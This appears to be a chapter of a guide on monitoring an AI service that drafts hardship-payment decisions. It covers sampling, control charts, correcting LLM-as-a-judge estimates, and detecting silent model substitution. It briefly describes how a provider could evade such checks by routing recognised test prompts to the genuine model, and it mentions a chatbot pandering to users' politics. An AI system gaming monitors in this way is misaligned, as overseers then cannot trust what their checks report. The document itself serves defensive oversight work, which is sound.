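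Suppose the agency began using the hardship service with the 6 per cent error rate measured in its first test. The government has since relaxed the payment rules, so the service now recommends refusal in 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly drafts, down from 7,000.

### The monitoring plan

The agency's case system can count some things for every draft at almost no cost. Other measures need an expert to decide cases again.

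| Measure | How often | Who sees it first | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications sent and drafts returned | Daily | Case-system team | The two numbers differ |
| Blank or cut-off drafts | Daily | Case-system team | More than five in a day |
| Share of drafts recommending refusal | Weekly | Head of hardship payments | Below 17.5% or above 22.5% |
| Drafts that officers override | Weekly | Review manager | Outside the range of the past 12 weeks |
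| Refusals signed with attachments unopened | Weekly | Review manager | Any increase |
| Errors in 400 cases that experts decide again | Monthly | Head of hardship payments and internal audit | The running total of excess errors reaches 5 |
| Successful appeals | Each case | Head of hardship payments | The cause could affect other applicants |

The limits for refusals allow for chance variation. There are about 2,300 drafts a week, so if the true share of refusals is 20 per cent, the weekly figure will nearly always fall within 2.5 points of that. When the government relaxed the rules, this count would have set off an alert, which the rule change would have explained. The same shift without a rule change would be a good reason to investigate.

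The case system could also compare refusal rates for long and short applications. If the service had recommended refusal in 35 per cent of applications with more than 3,000 words of attachments and 18 per cent of the rest, then months before the warehouse worker appealed, the agency would have had a strong hint of the word limit that harmed her.

To measure the error rate, experts have to check a sample of cases. The agency draws the cases at random from its own case system after officers have signed them. An expert reads the full application and decides it without seeing the draft or the officer's decision, then compares their own decision with both. This gives one error rate for the drafts and another for the signed decisions. At 20 minutes a case, 400 cases take about 133 hours, or three to four weeks of full-time work for one officer. A second expert should decide some of the cases independently,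 because a new or tired expert can change the measured rate as easily as the service can.

Internal audit gets the monthly result at the same time as the head of hardship payments, whose targets may depend on the service staying in use.

### The Australian checklist

The monitoring chapter of the Australian AI technical standard has 18 criteria, numbered 124 to 141. The last two deal with handling incidents, and the table covers the other 16. Agencies "should" meet the first four and "must" meet the rest. The Digital Transformation Agency does not say who can carry out each criterion, so the table's last column is a judgement about who can do so for the hardship service.

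| Criterion | Subject | Can the buyer meet it without the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| 124–126 | Reports, alerts and monitoring tools | Yes |
| 127 | Using the findings to improve the system | No, the supplier makes the repairs |
| 128 | Periodic testing | Yes, by sending in test cases |
| 129 | Monitoring by the operating procedures, with staff who know when to intervene | Yes |
| 130 | Performance and drift | Yes, though not the cause of a change |
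| 131 | Health of the system and its infrastructure | Partly, it sees outages but not the supplier's error logs |
| 132 | Misuse and leaks in inputs and outputs | Yes, for what it sends and receives |
| 133 | Reliability, including recovery from faults | Partly, it cannot see the backup systems |
| 134 | How people work with the system | Yes |
| 135 | Unintended consequences | Yes |
| 136 | Transparency and explainability | Partly, it needs the supplier's logs |
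| 137 | Costs | Yes |
| 138 | Security, including the supplier's use of agency data | Partly, it relies on the supplier's word or an audit |
| 139 | Compliance | Partly, it needs the supplier's documents |

A buyer can therefore meet ten of these 16 criteria on its own, including those most likely to reveal harm to applicants. According to the notes on criterion 134, surveys are cheap, but an agency may learn more by interviewing users and watching them work. For the hardship service, sitting beside an officer for an hour would show whether she opens the attachments.

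The chapter tells agencies to define thresholds and test "periodically", but it gives no threshold, sample size or interval. An agency could meet criterion 130 by sampling 20 drafts a year, which would detect almost nothing.

### The gaps NIST found

American guidance doesn't supply those numbers either. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the problems that practitioners report. They wrote the paper for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers.

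Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. They had no agreed way to set a performance baseline or to decide how far results could move before someone had to act. They found drift hard to detect and had few reliable sets of correct answers to check outputs against, because those answers arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. They also struggled to combine logs from distributed systems.

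There are also gaps in what organisations tell each other and what they know about their users. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage. There is little research on how people and AI systems influence each other. The open questions listed include how often to monitor, who should do it, and how to combine automated and human checks.

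The report is good evidence that a benefits agency cannot simply look up a monitoring method. It is weaker evidence about which gaps matter most, because it sorts statements by theme and doesn't measure how many organisations have each problem. Older statistical methods, which factories and hospitals have used for decades, partly address several of these gaps.

### Drawing a stratified sample

If the agency drew 400 drafts at random from all 10,000, about 80 would recommend refusal. That is too few to learn much about refusals, the drafts that can do applicants the most harm. The agency can instead draw a stratified sample, which takes drafts from each group separately, with 200 from the 2,000 refusals and 200 from the 8,000 grants.

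Suppose the experts find 24 material errors among the refusals and 9 among the grants.

| Recommendation | Drafts in the month | Sample | Errors | Rate | Estimated faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2,000 | 200 | 24 | 12.0% | 240 |
| Grant | 8,000 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 360 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 33 | 6.0% | 600 |

It is tempting to divide 33 errors by 400 drafts and report 8.25 per cent. That figure is wrong because refusals make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the month's drafts. Each sampled refusal stands for 10 drafts, and each sampled grant stands for 40. The agency has to weight each rate by the group's real share:

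0.2 × 12.0% + 0.8 × 4.5% = 6.0%

The pooled figure would have overstated the month's faulty drafts by 225.

The 95 per cent interval for the overall error rate is about 3.5 to 8.5 per cent, slightly wider than a simple random sample would give. But the interval for refusals narrows from roughly 7–21 per cent to 8–17 per cent, which matters more for a service that can wrongly deny people money.

The weights need updating every month. If the government tightened the rules again and refusals returned to 7,000, the same two error rates would give an overall rate of 9.75 per cent. The service would be no worse at either kind of case, but it would handle more of the kind it gets wrong more often. The agency should therefore report the two rates alongside the overall rate.

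### A control chart for the monthly rate

Even if the service never changes, the number of errors will vary from month to month by luck. A control chart separates this variation from real change by plotting each month's rate against fixed limits. *P Chart*, a guide to charts for proportions, puts the limits three standard deviations from the baseline:

limit = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline of 6 per cent and 400 randomly drawn cases, the upper limit is about 9.6 per cent, so 39 or more errors would exceed it. For the stratified sample, the agency would plot the weighted rate, and the limit would be about 9.8 per cent. If the true error rate stayed at the baseline, a monthly simple random sample would exceed its limit by chance about once in 40 years.

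A limit that causes so few false alarms also makes detection slow. If the true error rate rises to 9 per cent, the experts should expect 36 errors a month, which is under the limit. A month's sample has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching 39, so the alarm takes about three months on average, and more than six months one time in ten. Officers would receive about 300 extra faulty drafts in each of those months.

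Recalculating the baseline from recent results can also make the chart miss a gradual decline. *P Chart* distinguishes an initial study, in which the limits are calculated from the data, from later monitoring against existing limits. If the benefits agency averaged each new month's results into the baseline, a slow rise in errors would also raise the limit. The agency should keep the baseline fixed and reset it only for a known reason, such as the new payment rules.

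The limits on the chart show the service's normal range of error, which may not be acceptable. A service whose error rate stayed at 6 per cent for years would never cross them, even though it would fail the pass mark the agency set before the first test. The chart therefore needs a second line showing the pass mark.

### Adding up small signals

According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, ordinary control charts detect large shifts quickly but small ones slowly, because they use each month's results separately. A cumulative-sum chart combines each month's results with those from earlier months. ISO's *Control charts*, an international standard on this method, covers yes-or-no results such as whether a draft is faulty.

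The agency first chooses the rise it most wants to catch, here from 24 errors a month to 36. It then counts only the errors above the halfway point, 30:

new total = old total + this month's errors − 30, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose the experts find 34, 33 and 35 errors in three successive months. All three counts are below the ordinary chart's limit of 39, so it signals no problem. A running total of each month's excess over 30 rises from 4 to 7 to 12. Here 30 is the halfway point between the usual count and the higher count the agency wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that using the halfway point detects the chosen shift with the shortest average wait of any chart with the same rate of false alarms.

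The agency also has to choose the total at which it acts. These are approximate averages for simple random samples of 400:

| Alarm rule | Wait if the rate rises to 9% | Wait if it rises to 7.5% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 errors in one month | 3 months | 17 months | One in 40 years |
| Running total of 10 | 2.3 months | 9 months | One in 40 years |
| Running total of 5 | 1.6 months | 4 months | One in 4 years |

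The running total detects the large rise less than a month sooner and the small one about eight months sooner, with no more false alarms than before. The statistical software company SigmaXL similarly reports that a cumulative-sum chart finds a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 samples, while an ordinary chart takes about 43.

A lower threshold detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms, each of which takes a few days of expert time to investigate. The agency in the example sets its threshold at 5 because one false alarm every four years is a small burden compared with hundreds of extra faulty drafts. But if it kept ten such charts, for different offices or types of claim, it would get a false alarm about every five months, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

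After a known change to the service, the agency can start the total partway to the threshold instead of at zero. In SigmaXL's example, this head start reduces the number of samples needed to detect a small shift from about 10 to 6, but slightly increases false alarms.

### Using another AI as the grader

Experts can check 400 drafts a month, but a second language model could check all 10,000, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The second model needs the full application from the agency's own files, because if it received only the supplier's shortened text, it could not detect that part of a letter was missing.

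Suppose the grader catches 80 per cent of faulty drafts but also flags 7 per cent of sound ones.

| | Faulty drafts | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 658 | 1,138 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,742 | 8,862 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 11.4 per cent of drafts, almost twice the true error rate, and more than half of its flags are wrong. Sound drafts are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the real errors it catches.

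Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The corrected estimate is (0.114 − 0.07) / (0.80 − 0.07), or 6.0 per cent. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on uncorrected scores almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

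The agency can learn the catch rate and the false-flag rate only by having people check a sample that the grader has also marked. Small mistakes in these rates can greatly change the reported error rate. If the false-flag rate were really 7 per cent, an agency that believed it was 5 per cent would report an error rate of 8.5 per cent, while one that believed it was 9 per cent would report 3.4 per cent. To estimate the false-flag rate to within two percentage points, experts would have to check about 625 sound drafts.

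The grader may therefore save no work. If experts check 400 random drafts and count the errors, they can estimate the error rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. Using the same 400 drafts to correct the grader's rate gives an estimate accurate only to within about 3.6 points, however many drafts the grader marks. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected grader has its best chance of beating human checking when about half the answers are wrong, which is far from the error rate of a working public service. None of the seven graders they tested on a popular chatbot comparison beat human checking, although one did on an easier test.

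A grader is more useful for detecting change. If the true error rate rose to 9 per cent, the share of drafts flagged would rise from 11.4 to 13.6 per cent. With 10,000 drafts, chance rarely changes that share by more than one point, so the agency would almost certainly notice within a month. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount if the error rate held steady and the grader began to flag 9.3 per cent of sound drafts. The agency needs the experts' sample to tell which of the two happened.

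The correction still works if the true error rate changes, provided that the grader's catch rate and false-flag rate stay the same. Those rates can change when the service gets a new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on exam answers from two models. He scored each grader by its catch rate minus its false-flag rate, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 with the first model's answers and 0.09 with the second's. At 0.09, a one-point error in the share flagged becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected error rate.

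In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying one model's correction to both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A benefits agency that kept using its old correction after a model update could approve a service that had got worse. Whenever the model changes, the agency should have experts check a fresh sample before relying on the trend in the grader's scores.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

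Experts who review a sample of decisions can check whether each decision fits the file, but not whether the file is missing evidence. If an applicant never sent her employer's letter because the form was confusing, an expert will agree with the refusal even though she was entitled to the payment.

Mistaken payments may come to light later, for example when tax records show undeclared wages. After a refusal, the agency usually has no reason to look again, and the applicant borrows money or goes without. An agency that relied only on errors that came to light would see overpayments but very few wrongful refusals, and might make the service stricter in response.

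The benefits agency can fill part of this gap by contacting 100 refused applicants a month, chosen at random, and asking for any evidence missing from their files. If 8 turn out to have been entitled to payment, the true share among all 2,000 people refused is probably between 4 and 15 per cent, or roughly 80 to 300 people. The applicants who don't reply may be the ones in the worst trouble.

Counting successful appeals misses most wrong refusals, although it may cost less than checking a sample of decisions. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 people refused a payment were entitled to it, 20 people appeal and 15 win. Dividing 15 by 2,000 gives an error rate of 0.75 per cent, a tenth of the real 7.5 per cent. If the agency instead used the share of appeals that succeed, 75 per cent, its estimate for all refusals would be ten times too high. Both figures depend on who appeals, and Rao and colleagues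 note that people may not report a problem if doing so is too burdensome or if they don't know they can. Appeals also don't reveal payments made by mistake, because nobody appeals against those.

The number of appeals can also change even when the quality of the service doesn't. It might double after a new advice centre opens, for example, or halve if the form becomes harder to fill in.

A single appeal can still reveal a fault that affects many cases. The warehouse worker's appeal could expose the 3,000-word limit, which would have affected every applicant with long attachments. Someone should identify the error behind each successful appeal and check how many other cases it affected. Criterion 135 of the Australian standard calls for channels where people can contest outcomes, and suggests considering anonymous ones. A claimant might use an anonymous channel if she fears annoying the agency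 that pays her.

### Checking groups of applicants

Suppose one applicant in ten writes in a language other than English, and the error rate for this group rises from 6 to 15 per cent. The overall rate rises only to 6.9 per cent, so the ordinary control chart would take about four years on average to give an alarm.

A random sample of 400 cases a month includes about 40 of these applicants, as few as in the first test. Combining six months of samples gives about 240, but by then the fault may have harmed hundreds of people. Instead, the agency can draw an extra 60 cases from this group each month and weight them as it does the refusals.

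An agency that compares error rates between groups should choose a few groups in advance, based on how the service could plausibly fail them, rather than check every possible group. If it tests 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look different through luck alone. The agency should confirm any difference with a new sample before it draws conclusions.

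An AI grader needs the same checks, because it may flag sound drafts more often for applicants whose letters are translated or badly spelled. If so, applying the same correction to all applicants would make the service look worse for those applicants than it is. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to reduce such biases, but warns that it may not protect groups missing from the human-checked data and recommends using it alongside human oversight in high-stakes work.

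Samples of outputs leave out people who did not apply. The notes to criterion 135 suggest looking for demographic groups that are not using the system. If the agency changed its online form and the share of applicants who write in another language then fell from 10 to 6 per cent, every error rate could stay the same, because the service drafts nothing for people who gave up. The agency could find them only by comparing its applicants with the population it is meant to serve.

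## Detecting changes made by the supplier

A jump in the monthly error rate can come from a change in the benefits agency's applicants or a change in the service. The agency can check whether the service has changed by running old applications through it again, because the inputs stay the same. If the new drafts differ from the old ones by more than drafts usually vary between runs, something has changed at the supplier or at a company further up the supply chain.

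### What can change behind the same name

| What changes | Possible effect on a hardship draft | Does fixing the model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new model writes shorter summaries and drops evidence | Yes, until the developer retires the old version |
| Hidden instructions | The supplier tells the model to rank payslips above letters | No |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks a letter that describes violence at home | No |
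| Retrieval index | The search fetches last year's income limit | No |
| Numerical precision | The model makes more slips with dates and amounts | It should, but the agency cannot check |
| Substituted model | A cheaper model drafts some or all of the summaries | It should, but the agency cannot check |

A company can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. The model keeps the same name, but some of its outputs change.

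Some changes are unintended by the supplier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the Grok model on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the faults went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

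### Staying on one version

Many developers let customers pin a version by naming a dated version of the model in each request instead of the latest one. In the hardship service, the supplier sends the requests, so the agency has to ask the supplier to pin the version and record it in the log. Test results then stay relevant for longer, although pinning doesn't prevent changes to other parts of the service.

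An agency can pin a version only until the developer retires it. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months, according to the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. A request for a retired model may fail, which the agency would notice at once, or it may go to a different model. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models, began sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer one about twice the size. It announced this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept using the old name without knowing the model had changed.

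Staying on an old version as long as possible also has drawbacks. Developers change models partly to block newly discovered ways of misusing them, and an agency that skips several versions faces a bigger change when it finally upgrades.

Criterion 118 of the Australian standard requires agencies to apply readiness checks and change management when they deploy a system. According to the notes, this typically includes understanding what automatic model updates would do in live use and what options there are to disable them. The Digital Transformation Agency treats such notes as guidance unless it specifies otherwise, so an agency could arguably meet the criterion without asking whether it can turn updates off. The benefits agency should still ask the supplier and get the answer in writing, since the setting may be in the supplier's account with the developer.

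### Comparing the old and new versions

Suppose the supplier gives 30 days' notice that it will replace the model. The agency asks for access to both versions, with the same instructions, filters and limits as the live service, and runs its fixed test set of 400 applications on each. It runs the old version twice to learn how much the results vary when the model stays the same.

Officials then mark the 1,200 drafts against the agreed answers without knowing which version produced them. At five minutes a draft, this takes 100 hours, or nearly three weeks of one officer's time, so the agency has to start soon after the notice arrives.

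In this illustrative example, the old version makes 24 material errors in its first run and 25 in its second. Seven drafts that were right become wrong, and six that were wrong become right. The new version makes 42 errors, which raises the rate from 6 to 10.5 per cent:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 346 | 30 | 376 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 12 | 24 |
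| Total | 358 | 42 | 400 |

McNemar's test, the one that compared the service with the officers, uses only the 42 applications on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, about half of those would have got worse and half better. In its squared form, the test gives:

(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

The threshold in this form is 1.96², or 3.84. A figure of 7.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, meaning two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in a thousand. For the two runs of the old version, the figure is 0.08.

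Comparing results on the same applications makes the test more sensitive. The 95 per cent intervals for the two error rates overlap (4.1 to 8.8 and 7.9 to 13.9 per cent), so a manager who looked only at those rates might decide that the difference was due to chance. At 10,000 applications a month, that difference would mean 450 more faulty drafts each month.

The test can still miss a smaller decline. If 15 drafts got worse and 9 got better, the error rate would rise to 7.5 per cent, adding 150 faulty drafts a month, but the test result would be only 1.5. The agency should therefore decide beforehand how large a rise it will accept, as it did with the pass mark.

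The agency should also look at the total number of changes. If 21 drafts had got worse and 21 had got better, the error rate would have stayed at 6 per cent and McNemar's test would have given zero. But 42 applications would have had a different result, compared with 13 when the agency reran the old version, and some applicants who got a correct draft from the old version would now get a faulty one.

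Someone then reads the 30 drafts that got worse. If 22 of them leave out information from the later pages of an attachment, the supplier may be able to correct this by changing its instructions. The agency then tests the correction on new cases.

### Releasing the new version gradually

Testing on old applications can't reveal every problem, so criterion 117 of the Australian standard requires a phased roll-out. The agency could send a random tenth of its applications, 1,000 a month, to the new version. If that version had the 10.5 per cent error rate, officers would get about 45 extra faulty drafts in the month, instead of the 450 from a full roll-out.

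For that tenth of cases, the agency can run both versions and show the officer only the new draft. Suppose the recommendations differ in 60 of the 1,000 cases. Experts can decide those 60 in about 20 hours and will learn much more than they would from 60 cases chosen at random. They also need to check some cases where the recommendations match, since both versions may be wrong or the new summary may have left out something the officer needed.

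The standard recommends that agencies be able to return to the last stable version. The switch should be automatic for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and a person should decide in all other cases. For example, more than five blank drafts in a day could trigger the automatic switch, while a rise in missing evidence would need someone to look at the cases first. The agency should test the switch before it needs it, and finish the roll-out well before the old version's retirement date, because it can't switch back after that.

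### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested models that are now long out of date. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

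Many readers of the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the paper showed only a change in behaviour. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had counted this as failure without checking whether the code was correct. When they removed the extra text for a later version of the paper, GPT-4's score rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June, so the code had improved.

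The essay found a different problem with the mathematics test, which at first used only prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so a change in guessing looked like a collapse in skill. The later version added 500 numbers that are not prime and still found a large drop in accuracy. But the added numbers were random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy to rule out. The essay's own test had excluded numbers with small factors and found all the models about equally poor. Both results may be right for the numbers used in each test.

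A benefits agency could make the same mistake by testing only with claims that should be refused. A new version that recommended refusing every claim would get a perfect score.

The formatting change would also matter to the agency, even though it does not make the model less capable. If the case system searches the last line for the word "refuse" and the new model puts it on the first, the officer may see a blank recommendation.

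Chen and colleagues also show why the agency should compare individual answers as well as overall scores. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. On opinion questions, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers changed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. These repeat runs were needed to estimate how much of the 27 per cent was ordinary variation.

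### Checking for changes that nobody announces

OpenAI had labelled both of those versions, so the researchers knew what to compare. To find an unannounced change, the agency has to keep checking. Having officials mark 400 drafts every week would take too long, but a computer can compare new drafts with old ones even if no one has checked which are correct.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a method that the benefits agency could use on its own. It picks 25 old applications, has the service draft each one 10 times, and stores the 250 drafts. Each week it does the same again. The software lines up two drafts of the same application and counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates:

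distance = average matches between two old drafts + average matches between two new drafts − 2 × average matches between an old and a new draft

If the service has not changed, a new draft resembles an old one about as closely as two old ones resemble each other, and the distance is near zero. Suppose two old drafts match at 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new draft match at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14), or 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the software shuffles the old and new drafts together many times and recalculates the distance each time. It reports a change if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 12 or more.

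With 10 answers to each prompt, the method detected a typical change, such as reduced precision or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested 31 services that nine companies offered in summer 2024, all based on Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the model Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said none of the companies saw the results before publication.

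A weekly check at the 5 per cent significance level would raise two or three false alarms a year. If the agency repeats the check at once and acts only when both runs show a change, false alarms should drop to about one every eight years, provided random errors in the two runs are independent. Each week, the agency would then have about a 60 per cent chance of catching a typical change, so it would usually detect the change within two or three weeks.

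The choice of applications matters as much as the statistics. If all 25 applications had come with short attachments, a lower word limit would have left every draft unchanged, and the check would have missed the fault that harmed the warehouse worker. The agency should include long letters and cases that depend on different payment rules. It should also spread the runs over the week, because a supplier might switch to a lighter model only at busy times.

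Two newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive but need closer access to the model. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) use log probabilities, which some services return to show how likely each possible token was. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the ten companies involved. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on a large marketplace for models return log probabilities.

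The 2026 study avoids that requirement by using "border inputs", short prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it gives the same word each time. Three answers from an unchanged tie will be identical by luck a quarter of the time, so one prompt would be unreliable, but five prompts would all give identical answers by luck only about once in a thousand checks. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to the newer Mistral model.

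| Method | Requests for each check | Access needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, marked by officials | 400 | Ordinary use of the service | Small declines in quality |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Ordinary use of the service | Slight loss of precision; changes that affect few requests |
| Border inputs | 15, after a search for suitable prompts and 250 reference answers | Short prompts sent straight to the model | Changes in the supplier's software; some models that hide their reasoning |
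| Log probabilities | About 10 | A model that returns these numbers | Changes in the supplier's software |

The benefits agency can use only the first two itself, because the hardship service accepts applications and returns drafts. The supplier can probably run at least one of the others on the developer's model. The agency could ask for the results each month, though it would have to take the supplier's word for them.

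### Changes that escape detection

A company that wanted to hide a substitution could probably do so. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested existing detection methods against several ways of cheating. When asked what they were, models usually gave their family name but seldom their correct size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make them give the name of a different model. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling a full-precision model from a reduced-precision version.

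Model Equality Testing also did worse here than in the original study. For smaller models at reduced precision, it detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time. For larger models, when only a fifth of the answers came from the reduced-precision version, it detected the change about as often as it would raise a false alarm. The faults at Anthropic affected a similar share of requests, so an accidental fault can be just as hard to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing it does not certify that a company is serving the right model.

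A company could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe this as a possible attack and do not report that any company has done it. The benefits agency can make its tests harder to recognise by sending test applications through the normal case system, mixed in with real ones and given ordinary-looking case numbers.

Some undetected changes may do little harm, but a buyer can't assume that the effect is always slight. In the same study, reduced precision lowered a large Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent, but it lowered a smaller model's score on harder mathematics problems from 20 to 15 per cent.

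A comparison also cannot detect a change made before its starting point, so if the supplier was already using a cheaper model when the agency stored its first 250 drafts, the weekly check will find nothing wrong. The agency cannot settle the matter by opening its own account with the developer, because the supplier's hidden instructions would make the drafts differ even if the model were the same. Cai and colleagues suggest running models on secure processors that can prove which weights are in use. In their trial this reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3 per cent, but only the company that runs the model can install the processors.

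### After an alarm

When two checks in a row detect a change, the agency asks the supplier whether it changed the model version, instructions, filters, retrieval settings, length limits or the company that runs the model. If the supplier says it made no changes but has not asked the model's developer the same questions, its answer is incomplete.

The agency reruns the fixed test set without waiting for the reply, because the alarm does not show whether the drafts got better or worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the difference in two services' answers and the difference in their accuracy. Officials mark the new drafts and compare the results case by case with those stored for the old version, as they would after a notice.

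If quality has not fallen, the agency stores 250 new drafts as the reference for later checks. It also records the dates of the last normal check and the first alarm, because an applicant who was refused between those dates may ask which version was used to draft her summary.

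## What stays hidden, and what outside assurance adds

The benefits agency can learn from the weekly check that the hardship service has changed, but not what happened inside it. All the agency's tests have this limit, because they involve only sending in applications and reading the drafts that come back. With enough cases, the agency can establish how often the service makes material errors on applications like those tested, whether it makes more of them for some groups, and how much its drafts vary from run to run.

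Rerunning past applications can't show an agency what the training data held. If the model's drafts are harsher on people who live in hostels, the agency can measure the difference, but it can't tell whether the model picked this up from old benefit decisions or from something else. Past applications are also a poor guide to new kinds of case, such as claims made after a flood closes every business in a town. A rerun also can't show why a model ignores a letter it received in full.

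### A fault in one application in 5,000

Suppose the supplier's software strips out currency symbols, so the service treats foreign wages as if they were in local currency. A payslip for 40,000 yen, worth a few hundred dollars, then looks like a large salary, and the service recommends refusal. If one application in 5,000 contains such a payslip, the service produces about two wrong drafts a month.

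The chance that a random test of 400 applications includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 7.7%

The test therefore has about an 8 per cent chance of including a case where the fault occurs. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the agency would need about 15,000 cases. Two officials would need 10,000 hours in total to agree on the right answers if each spent 20 minutes on every case. That is nearly six years of work for one official.

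Monthly sampling is better at finding the fault, but it is slow. Over a year the experts would check 4,800 cases and have a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least one affected by the fault. By then it would have affected about 24 applicants. The expert who found such a case would record it as one more error in a month that normally has about 24 errors, so the control chart would hardly move.

An engineer who read the supplier's code might notice the missing symbols in an afternoon. The agency could then confirm the fault with ten altered applications.

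### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test cases don't trigger. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. When they find a fault, they learn little about how to repair it.

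The paper describes several degrees of access. The last column applies them to the hardship service.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it might add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Error rates on the cases tested |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Which recommendations were close to a toss-up |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model remotely, without being able to copy its weights | Whether the model registers an applicant's nationality |
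| White-box | Examine, copy and retrain the model | Whether further training brings out hidden behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | The word limit and the currency fault |

Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with the example of a chatbot that may pander to its user's politics. Testers can collect conversations in which it doesn't, but it might do so in the next one. An auditor with access to the model's internal calculations could check whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't treat the two differently. The researchers concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

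A benefits agency would probably gain more from outside-the-box access to the supplier's own software than from access to the model's weights, because the software contains both the word limit and the currency fault.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals, since an auditor could leak trade secrets and stolen weights could let criminals run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking anything away. For example, they can write their tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run them on the real one. Some internal figures would still let an outsider reconstruct the weights, so the paper suggests a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

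Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. The paper argues that AI auditors under similar rules might pose no greater risk than a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Cost is a stronger objection for most agencies. A city that buys one summarising service can't afford to send a team of specialists to the model's developer, and the developer couldn't host a team from every customer.

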